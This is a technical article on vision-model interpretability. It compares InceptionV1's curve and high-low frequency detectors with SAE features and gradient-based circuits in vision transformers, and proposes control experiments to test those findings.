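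One block with 16 dimensions was active for drawn curves at every angle. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's output traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into harmonics, which are components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. To check that the higher harmonics weren't noise, the team fed the block an artificial signal with only the first harmonic plus a matching amount of random noise. The second and third harmonics then accounted for 0.04 per cent each.

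This rules out noise, but an ordinary ring of curve detectors would also produce higher harmonics. Suppose the detectors all have the same tuning curve $f$, centred on different angles $\theta_j$. If $f(\theta)=\sum_\omega a_\omega\cos\omega\theta$, then detector $j$ responds to a curve at angle $\theta$ with

$$f(\theta-\theta_j) = \sum_\omega a_\omega\cos\big(\omega(\theta-\theta_j)\big), \qquad \text{share of harmonic } \omega = \frac{a_\omega^2}{\sum_{\nu\ge1}a_\nu^2}$$

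For bell-shaped tuning curves with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the first three shares are about 54, 30 and 12 per cent, which is fairly close to the measured pattern. The block and the ring of detectors may therefore be two descriptions of the same activations. The block is more convenient because it doesn't depend on where an SAE's detectors fall.

The same caution applies to curve features in ViTs. The number of features in an SAE and the width of their petals depend partly on the SAE. A TopK SAE also limits how many features can be active at once, so a feature may be inactive just because a neighbour fits the curve slightly better. Fel and colleagues applied their method to a ViT, but they studied object classes, lighting and shadow in the final layer of DINOv3. Applying the method to the first layers and testing the resulting features with drawn curves would show whether a ViT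 also has one block that covers every angle.

### Curve features in a ViT

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the study with the 6,600 hand-labelled SAE features, also includes radial tuning curves for a ViT. Its researchers generated images in which each patch contains a curve, and varied the angle $\theta$ and the curvature $\kappa$. If $z_k(\theta,\kappa,n)$ is the activation of feature $k$ at patch $n$, the plotted value is

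$$r_k(\theta) = \max_{\kappa}\,\max_{n}\; z_k(\theta,\kappa,n)$$

The study measured each feature's response to an angle as its highest activation across all patches of all images with that angle. Each feature was active for a specific angle, and together the features covered the circle. They came from the supervised ViT's "second layer", which is probably the layer the study labels L2, where its curve circuit also has a curve detector.

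The labels came from photographs, and they correctly predicted how the features would respond to artificial curves. But the team tested fewer properties than Cammarata and colleagues did:

| Property | InceptionV1 neurons | ViT features |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | covers the circle, with some gaps | covers the circle |
| Curvature | measured separately from angle | only the best curvature counts |
| Corners | weaker response than to curves | not reported |
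| Colour and fill | little effect | not reported |
| Position | sliding filters make responses similar across the image | only the best patch counts |

Taking the maximum over both curvatures and patches hides how selective a feature is. A feature that responds to only one curvature in one patch could have the same plot as a feature that responds to any curvature in any patch. Plotting the same activations separately for each curvature and patch would distinguish these cases.

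A more serious problem is that a line detector could produce the same petal. If an arch, ∩, is 12 pixels wide and 4 pixels high and sits in the middle of a 16-pixel patch, its top is 2 pixels above the patch's centre. When the arch is turned upside down, that flat part is 2 pixels below the centre. A detector for a short horizontal line near the upper position would respond to the arch but not to the inverted copy, so it would look like a curve detector for one angle. Similar line detectors at other positions could cover the whole circle.

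The published description doesn't mention varying the curve's position within the patch, so this explanation remains possible. Two controls would test it by drawing straight lines at the same positions as the flat part of each curve, and by moving each curve around inside its patch. A real curve detector should respond more strongly to the curve than to the line and keep its preferred angle as the curve moves.

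Having a curve in every patch may also matter. If all the curves in an image have the same angle, the image looks like fish scales or roof tiles, and a feature for that texture could respond strongly. Drawing one curve on a plain background would rule this out and prevent attention from combining information from identical curves in neighbouring patches.

### How much of a curve fits in a patch?

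The curve neurons in mixed3b respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels. Within a 16-pixel patch, such an arc departs from a straight line by only

$$60-\sqrt{60^2-8^2} \approx 0.5 \text{ pixels}$$

and turns by about 15 degrees. To a detector that receives just one patch, it is practically a line. The ViT stimuli therefore can't show whether the network has anything like InceptionV1's large curve detectors. For those, it would have to combine information from several patches.

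A fairer comparison is with the small curve detectors in conv2d2, whose receptive fields are 19 × 19 pixels. These have echoes, but the study describes the ViT features as active for one specific angle. If the ViT features really lack echoes, they are more selective for the direction of the curve than their closest counterparts in InceptionV1. But because every curve is at a fixed position in the patch, a line detector might lack an echo too.

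One could test larger curves by drawing a single arc across many patches and recording each curve feature at every patch along it. If a feature responds at one patch of a wide arc, the arc could be replaced with a straight line tangent to it in that patch, which would barely change the patch but would change its neighbours. A large difference in activation would show that the feature uses the surrounding patches to detect the curve. Sliding the arc one pixel at a time would show whether the response depends on how the patch grid divides the arc.

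### From colour contrast to a curve

To find out how a ViT builds a curve feature, the researchers behind *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* started with L3#801, which responds to the upper half of a curve, like an arch. Working backwards, they identified the earlier features that contributed most to its activation. In forward order, the circuit is:

| Layer | Features | Contribute to |
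|---|---|---|
| 0 | colour contrasts | line detector L1#299 |
| 1 | L1#299 and other line detectors | curve detector L2#579 |
| 2 | L2#579 and line detectors | the more complex curve detector L3#801 |

Each step makes geometric sense. A thin green line on a purple background is a change from purple to green right beside a change back to purple, so a line detector can add the responses of two opposite colour-contrast detectors. An arch contains a rising line on the left, a flat one at the top and a falling one on the right, so a curve detector can add the responses of three line detectors.

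The team found one similar circuit each in DINOv2 and CLIP, leading to the curve features L3#87 and L3#141. In both, lines at different angles combine to form a curve. This agreement is useful because the three networks were trained on different tasks, and DINOv2 also has smaller patches. But the team trained all the SAEs on the same photographs and traced all the circuits the same way, so a bias in the method could affect all three results.

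The researchers call the ViT circuit "mechanistically similar" to circuits in InceptionV1. Elsewhere they write more cautiously that convolutional networks and ViTs may have similar mechanisms, although the first layers of ViTs depend more on individual patches. To tell which wording the evidence supports, we need to know what the connections in the circuit measure.

### What a connection in the circuit measures

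In InceptionV1, a connection is a fixed weight. A ViT has no such weight between feature $u$ in one layer and feature $d$ in the next, so the team estimates how much $u$ contributes to a chosen quantity $m$ through $d$:

$$I(u\to d)=\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial m}{\partial d_j}\,\frac{\partial d_j}{\partial u_i}\,(u_i-u_i')$$

This formula sums the one from the previous section over every pair of tokens $i$ and $j$, and $u_i'$ is again the feature's median. For the curve circuit, $m$ is the activation of L3#801. The first derivative measures how much $m$ would change if $d$ increased slightly at token $j$, and the second measures how much $d$ would change if $u$ increased slightly at token $i$.

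Suppose a line feature has an activation of 2 and a median of 0. A small increase in it raises a curve feature by 0.3 times as much, and a small increase in the curve feature raises L3#801 by 0.5 times as much. The connection's score is then $0.5\times0.3\times2=0.3$. In each layer, the team keeps the features whose connections to the features already selected in the next layer have the highest total scores.

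Computing every pair of tokens separately would be very slow, but the team needs only the sum, so they added up the terms for $j$ before taking the second derivative. This made the calculation about 200 times faster, and a circuit now takes a few seconds per image. They also removed or rescaled some parts of the gradient, because attention and LayerNorm make gradients in ViTs noisy. Without this correction, the circuits for image classes preserved only 74 per cent of the supervised ViT's class score, instead of 94 per cent.

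For InceptionV1, the contribution $w_ix_i$ is exact. The ViT score is exact only if everything between the two features is linear, which it isn't. Suppose either of two line features is enough to activate a curve feature:

$$d = 1-(1-u_1)(1-u_2)$$

When both are fully active, at $u_1=u_2=1$, a small change in either one has no effect on $d$. Both therefore score zero, although removing both would reduce $d$ from 1 to 0. The formula can miss a cause whenever the network has another one that is enough to produce the same effect.

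The team checked its connections by removing features, but only in circuits for image classes. In the supervised ViT, removing the selected features in one layer reduced the activations of the selected features in later layers by an average of 54.5 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for randomly selected features. Both figures are averages over sets of many sizes, including very large ones, which helps to explain why even random selections had such a large effect. The result suggests that the method finds real influences, but it doesn't show that every connection in the curve circuit is real. To test the connection between L1#299 and L2#579, one could set L1#299 to its median and measure how far L2#579 falls, then repeat the test with other layer-1 features that are equally active.

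### Does the ViT use InceptionV1's algorithm?

The main thing missing from the ViT circuit is position. An arch, ∩, and a bowl, ∪, contain lines at the same three angles. The arch has the rising line on the left and the falling line on the right, and the bowl has them reversed. A curve detector that responded only to which line angles were present couldn't distinguish the two. In InceptionV1, each weight belongs to a particular position in the filter, so a neuron can respond only when the rising line is on the left. The ViT circuit has one number per connection, summed over all tokens, so it can't show how the network distinguishes an arch from a bowl.

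A ViT could probably detect curves in two ways. It could build a detector for a small arch within one patch if its line features respond only to lines in a particular part of the patch. The MLP could then add a feature for a rising line on the left to one for a falling line on the right, without using attention. For a larger arch, attention would have to bring in information about lines in neighbouring patches and keep track of which side each one came from.

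Splitting the sum in the formula would help separate these possibilities. The terms with $i=j$ measure influence within a patch, and the others measure influence between patches. This wouldn't require computing all the pairs, which made the full calculation slow. For the last step of the circuit, one could choose a single patch where L3#801 is active and compute the gradient of its activation there. One backward pass gives the contribution of every layer-2 feature at every patch. Moving a short line within a patch would show whether L1#299 responds to lines anywhere in the patch or only in one part of it.

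L3#801 might be mostly a copy of L2#579, because the residual stream carries information from each layer to the next. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so each layer has to compute its curve features again from the layer before. The study examined copying in a different circuit, the one for Granny Smith apples, by comparing the directions of features in neighbouring layers. In seven of the ten pairs of layers, the strongest connection joined the features with the most similar directions, as expected if the network were mostly copying features. In one of the other pairs, two features had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a feature in the next layer, while their sum had a similarity of 0.62, which looks more like a new combination. The same comparison for L2#579 and L3#801 would show whether the curve circuit is closer to copying or to combining features.

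InceptionV1's algorithm also depends on inhibition. Curves that bend the wrong way produce the strongest negative values in a curve neuron, and *Curve Detectors* uses absolute values in some attribution images to show inhibiting features too. The ViT method would probably miss these features. A rare feature has a median of zero, so if it is inactive in the image, $u_i-u_i'=0$ and its score is zero, however strongly it would have suppressed the curve feature. If an inhibiting feature is active, its score is negative, so a procedure that keeps the highest scores is unlikely to select it. A better test would be to show the network an arch, artificially activate a layer-1 or layer-2 feature for the opposite curve, and see whether L3#801's activation falls.

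The label for the first step of the circuit is also uncertain. In the study, "colour" includes any abrupt change of colour, so a feature that responds to a border between black and white might have received this label. Such a feature would be closer to a Gabor filter than to InceptionV1's green-purple contrast units. Converting the image to grey would test this quickly. If the layer-0 features and L1#299 stay active, the line detector doesn't depend on hue.

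The researchers acknowledge some of these limits. Their method captures attention and the MLPs only indirectly, through gradients, and doesn't explain what either does. They consider many interactions between tokens redundant but accept that some could be important. They also leave out the joint effects of features, and point out that even images of the same class may activate different pathways. Curves might vary in the same way, with the network detecting the rim of a clock and the back of a cat through different features.

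Three circuits are too few to show how ViTs usually build curves. The next step would be to trace every curve feature in layers 2 and 3 on many drawn images and, for comparison, an equal number of colour or texture features. If line detectors contribute just as much to those, their presence in the curve circuits means little. If the ViT builds all its curve features the same way, the circuit for a curve rotated by 90 degrees should contain line detectors rotated by the same amount. One could then build a curve detector by hand from the ViT's line features, as Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did for InceptionV1, and compare its responses with those of the learned one.

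## Do high-low frequency detectors appear?

Nobody seems to have tested whether vision transformers learn high-low frequency detectors. The survey of 6,600 hand-labelled ViT features has no category for them, and such a feature could easily have been labelled as texture, lines or miscellaneous patterns. The missing category isn't evidence that the detectors are absent, since nobody had been looking for them in InceptionV1 before they were found there. Several studies measure how ViTs handle fine and coarse detail, but most concern whole networks, and none used a border between fine and smooth texture as a stimulus.

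### How InceptionV1 builds its detectors

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and colleagues tested InceptionV1's fifteen detectors with artificial images that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the border between the patterns and varied the ratio of their frequencies. Each detector responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the detectors covered the full circle, as the curve detectors do.

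A detector could get its direction from earlier units that already have one, or from the way it arranges units that have none. The weights mostly support the second explanation. In conv2d2, the strongest inputs to all the detectors fall into the same two clusters, one for fine textures and one for smooth ones. If $H(u,v)$ and $L(u,v)$ are the activities of these clusters at position $(u,v)$, a detector computes roughly

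$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b+\sum_{u,v} S(u,v)\,\big[H(u,v)-L(u,v)\big]\Big)$$

where $S$ is positive on the side that should be fine and negative on the side that should be smooth. Take just two positions, with $S=1$ on the left, $S=-1$ on the right and $b=0$. Fine texture on the left ($H=1$, $L=0$) and smooth on the right ($H=0$, $L=1$) gives $1+1=2$. Fine texture on both sides gives $1-1=0$, and swapping the sides gives $-2$, which ReLU turns into zero.

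To check that the clusters were real, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the weights from each input channel $c$ as

$$W_c(u,v)\approx a_c\,s_H(u,v)+a'_c\,s_L(u,v)$$

The channel strengths $a_c$ and $a'_c$ can't be negative, but the spatial patterns $s_H$ and $s_L$ can. When the team tested the network on patterns of a single frequency, one group of channels responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of angle. The two spatial patterns were nearly opposite, which is why the formula for $h$ needs only one $S$. InceptionV1 compresses its channels in a bottleneck between these layers, which may make the two groups unusually clean, but the team found similar groups in networks without this bottleneck.

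Neuron 181 in conv2d2 is an input that fits less neatly. It is a texture-contrast unit that already has a direction, but it seems to contribute in the same way as the other fine-texture units.

In the next layer, mixed3b, the detectors mainly help find object boundaries. Of the 20 neurons with the largest weights from them, eight take part in some form of boundary detection. A detector for vertical boundaries, for example, takes strong positive input from both fine-left and fine-right detectors, so it responds whichever side is fine. Negative weights let a neuron respond only where a surface continues without a break.

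The families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 also cover the full circle, and a version of AlexNet trained on scenes instead of objects has candidates for at least three directions.

### A similar pattern in the mouse brain

Neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex seem to have a related preference. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at 5,100 ImageNet photographs. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses, used the network to generate 20 very different images that should all excite that neuron, and showed those images to the same mice.

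Many neurons had a receptive field in two parts. One part required a fixed pattern, while the other responded to any piece of a particular texture. Images the team built from this two-part description evoked 86 per cent of the response to the original generated images, compared with only 31 per cent for images that treated the whole receptive field as texture. In about 77 per cent of neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part.

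The team then filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with striped patterns, and 99.1 per cent of neurons preferred an image with a border to one with uniform stripes. The stripes on either side of the preferred border differed only in frequency for 39.2 per cent of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6 per cent, and in both for 38.3 per cent. But these figures come from the predictive network, since the team didn't show the bird images to the mice.

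Ding and colleagues compare the neurons directly with high-low frequency detectors and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding boundaries. The abstract of their earlier preprint, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025), *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, went further, suggesting that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems", but the published abstract omits that sentence. The parallel makes the feature look less like a quirk of InceptionV1, but it doesn't predict what a ViT will learn, because a patch embedding lacks the overlapping receptive fields that convolutional units and neurons in the visual cortex have.

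### What a ViT would have to compute

A patch embedding can't measure how much fine detail a patch contains, because that requires a nonlinearity. The same is true of computing the sum of squares $C^2+S^2$ for a striped pattern.

The first MLP could provide it. Some of its hidden units could respond to fine stripes in the left half of the patch and others to fine stripes in the right half. If the MLP's output adds the left-hand units and subtracts the right-hand ones, the token receives

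$$d = H_{\text{left}}-H_{\text{right}}$$

which is a simple high-low frequency detector for a border inside the patch, after just one block.

Detecting a border between two patches also requires attention. In block 1, a head could copy raw detail from the neighbouring patch so that the MLP can measure the detail in both patches. Or the first MLP could measure the detail in every patch, and a head in block 2 could compare the results. The second option looks easier because the head has to copy only one or two numbers, whereas raw detail could fill all of its 64 dimensions.

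Comparing patches matters because InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors cover a large area. The detectors whose weights the article examines use 3 × 3 convolutions in mixed3a, so each has a receptive field of 43 × 43 pixels, nearly three patches wide in ViT-B/16. A detector that works only inside one 16-pixel patch would be much smaller.

### How accessible is each frequency?

Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, measured how well a linear model can read the frequency content of an image from a ViT's activations. They used CLIP ViT-L/14, CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINOv2 ViT-B, with 10,000 images each from ImageNet and COCO, another photograph collection. They converted each image to grey, divided its frequencies into 12 bands, and calculated the share of energy in each. The score is the correlation between the true and predicted shares on images that the linear model hadn't seen.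 The table gives the average over all bands for ImageNet:

| Model | Patch embedding | Middle of network | Last block | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

At the patch embedding, the lowest band scored about 0.4 to 0.6, the next band about half as much, and the highest band 0.15 to 0.35. In the middle of the network, scores were high in every band. Kitessa and Zhao consider this consistent with the patch embedding acting as a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse patterns and removes fine ones.

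The low scores have a simpler explanation. For the patch embedding, the linear model received the average of all the patch tokens,

$$\frac1N\sum_n z_n = E\,\bar x+b+\bar p$$

where $\bar x$ is the average patch and $\bar p$ the average position vector. This is linear in the pixels, whereas the energy in a band depends on their squares. If the test set contained the negative of every photograph, the correlation would be close to zero in every band, however much detail $E$ preserved. Any success must come from regularities in photographs, such as bright skies usually being smooth. Averaging also cancels most fine patterns, as it does when a neuron is labelled from whole images.

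Two of the three patch embeddings have enough channels to keep all the information in a patch. CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 use 14-pixel patches, which contain 588 numbers each, and have 1,024 and 768 channels respectively. Only CLIP ViT-B/32 has to discard most of each patch's dimensions, and it does have the lowest score.

A separate problem is that the score for band 1, the lowest band, may partly measure brightness, which the average token represents directly. Before the frequency analysis, Kitessa and Zhao multiply each image by a Hann window, which fades it to zero at the edges. This turns even a plain grey image into a bright blob with energy at the lowest frequencies. They then remove the zero-frequency term, but the window has already leaked 1.25 times as much brightness energy as that term contained into band 1. If an image's average brightness is twice its standard deviation, roughly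 two thirds of the remaining energy is leaked brightness. Subtracting the average before applying the window would prevent this, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

The rise by the middle of the network is more informative, especially for DINOv2, because both of its measurements use the average patch token, while CLIP's later ones use the classification token. DINOv2 computes quantities that track how much fine and coarse detail an image contains somewhere in its first six blocks. High-low frequency detectors need such quantities, at least locally. But the study has no measurements between the patch embedding and block 6, so the change could happen in the first block or several blocks later.

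### Does attention smooth detail away?

A common argument is that attention acts as a low-pass filter, which might make detectors for fine texture harder to maintain. Kitessa and Zhao cite a 2022 paper by Peihao Wang and colleagues for this argument. If two patches each give weight $a$ to themselves and $1-a$ to the other, their average stays the same, but the difference between them is multiplied by $2a-1$. With $a=0.75$, the difference halves in each layer, so a sixteenth of it remains after four layers.

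That calculation leaves out the residual stream and the matrix that determines what a head writes. If the head multiplies what it copies by $v$ and adds it to the token, the average changes by a factor of $1+v$ and the difference by $1+v(2a-1)$. With $v=-1$ and $a=0.75$, these factors are 0 and 0.5, so the layer removes the average and keeps half the difference. Attention can therefore sharpen as well as smooth, and finding out which it does requires examining a trained network.

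The experimental evidence concerns whole networks. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) tested classifiers on images with either the fine or the coarse detail filtered out. ViT-B did better than a ResNet on coarse detail but worse on fine detail. ConViT-B, Twins-SVT-L and Swin-B, three transformers with more built-in local structure, matched ViT-B on coarse detail and beat it on fine detail. The paper suggests repeated smoothing by attention as a possible cause of ViT-B's weakness on fine detail, but accuracy can't show which layer lost the detail or whether the network had learned to ignore it.

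*Inception Transformer* (2022) reports, based on Fourier spectra, that ViTs capture low-frequency signals well but capture few high-frequency ones. To address this, it sends some channels through pooling and convolution instead of attention.

These arguments involve two kinds of frequency that are easy to confuse. Attention smooths across the grid of tokens, where the finest pattern alternates from one patch to the next and has a period of 32 pixels in ViT-B/16. Each token's channels store finer detail. Once an MLP has measured the amount of fine texture, every token in a textured region has a similar value, so averaging them changes little. Smoothing mainly affects the region's border. If four patches in a row have fine-texture values of 8, 8, 0 and 0, averaging each with its neighbours gives about 8, 5.3, 2.7 and 0 (assuming the end values continue in both directions), so the border is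 less sharp but still easy to detect.

### Contrast sensitivity in humans and image encoders

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, ran classic vision experiments on 45 image encoders. In the detection tests, they compared a plain field with a Gabor pattern that varied in brightness, between red and green, or between yellow and violet. The wavelengths ranged from 120 pixels to about 2. In the masking tests, they added a Gabor to a background of stripes or noise, which makes it harder for people to see. They measured an encoder's response as the angle between its output vectors for the two images,

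$$S=\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{F_T\cdot F_R}{\lVert F_T\rVert\,\lVert F_R\rVert}$$

where $F_T$ is the output with the Gabor and $F_R$ the output without it.

For the score, they multiplied the faintest contrast people can detect in each condition by factors from 0.5 to 2, then calculated the rank correlation between this factor and $S$. A score near 1 means that the encoder's $S$ is about the same in all conditions for patterns at the human threshold, and that it rises with the factor.

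| Encoder | Brightness | Red-green | Yellow-violet | Masking by stripes | Masking by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encoder | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| MAE ViT-B | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
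| ColorVideoVDP, a model of human vision | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Most detection scores for the ViTs are close to those with no encoder, so they show little resemblance to human contrast sensitivity. However, some versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP match human masking better than ColorVideoVDP does. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because photographs contain many patterns on top of other patterns but few faint ones on plain backgrounds.

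In another test, they compared how strongly the encoders responded to clearly visible stripes of different widths. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly followed the human results, and the finest stripes still strongly affected their outputs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention removes most fine detail. But all these results come from the encoders' final outputs, so they don't show what the first blocks compute.

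### A test for the first four blocks

The missing experiment would slightly extend the one on InceptionV1. It would use images with fine random texture on one side of a straight border and smooth random texture on the other, and record the activations of SAE features in the first four blocks. For ViT-B/16, typical wavelengths could be 4 pixels on the fine side and 16 on the smooth side. Both sides need the same average brightness and contrast, so that an ordinary edge detector isn't mistaken for a high-low frequency detector. Rotating the border in steps of 15 degrees gives 24 directions.

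Images with a single texture are the essential control. They should contain a seam between two separate samples of that texture, because the seam itself may create small accidental edges. With the border in the middle of a patch, the expected responses are:

| Feature | Fine left, smooth right | Smooth left, fine right | Fine on both sides | Smooth on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-low detector, fine side on the left | strong | none | near zero | near zero |
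| Boundary detector that ignores sides | strong | strong | near zero | near zero |
| Fine-texture feature | medium | medium | strong | near zero |
| Smooth-texture feature | medium | medium | near zero | strong |

A simple score for feature $k$ is its average response to the preferred arrangement minus the largest of the other three:

$$D_k = r_k(\text{fine},\text{smooth})-\max\big\{r_k(\text{smooth},\text{fine}),\;r_k(\text{fine},\text{fine}),\;r_k(\text{smooth},\text{smooth})\big\}$$

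Only a high-low detector should score well above zero. An SAE has thousands of features, and a few will score high by chance, so one should select candidates on half the texture samples and confirm them on the other half. An untrained ViT would give a baseline. The method should also recover most of the fifteen known detectors in InceptionV1.

Horizontal and vertical borders can also lie on a patch boundary. The patch on the fine side then contains only fine texture, and its pixels can be identical to those of the same patch in a single-texture control. If they are, any difference between the two patches' tokens must come from other patches through attention. Changing only the adjacent patches, and then only distant ones, would show whether the feature compares neighbours or responds to the whole image. Sliding the border one pixel at a time would show whether the response depends on the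 patch grid, as it does for the corner feature L0#5.

If the first four blocks contain no high-low frequency detectors, it would be worth searching up to about block 6. In convolutional networks, the detectors appear around 30 per cent of the way through, which corresponds to block 4 of 12, and a ViT might need an extra block or two to compare patches. If the detectors appear, one could suppress the fine-texture features on one side of the border and check whether the response falls. The same intervention on photographs would show whether L3#509, the feature for the left side of objects, uses changes in texture to find boundaries as InceptionV1 does.
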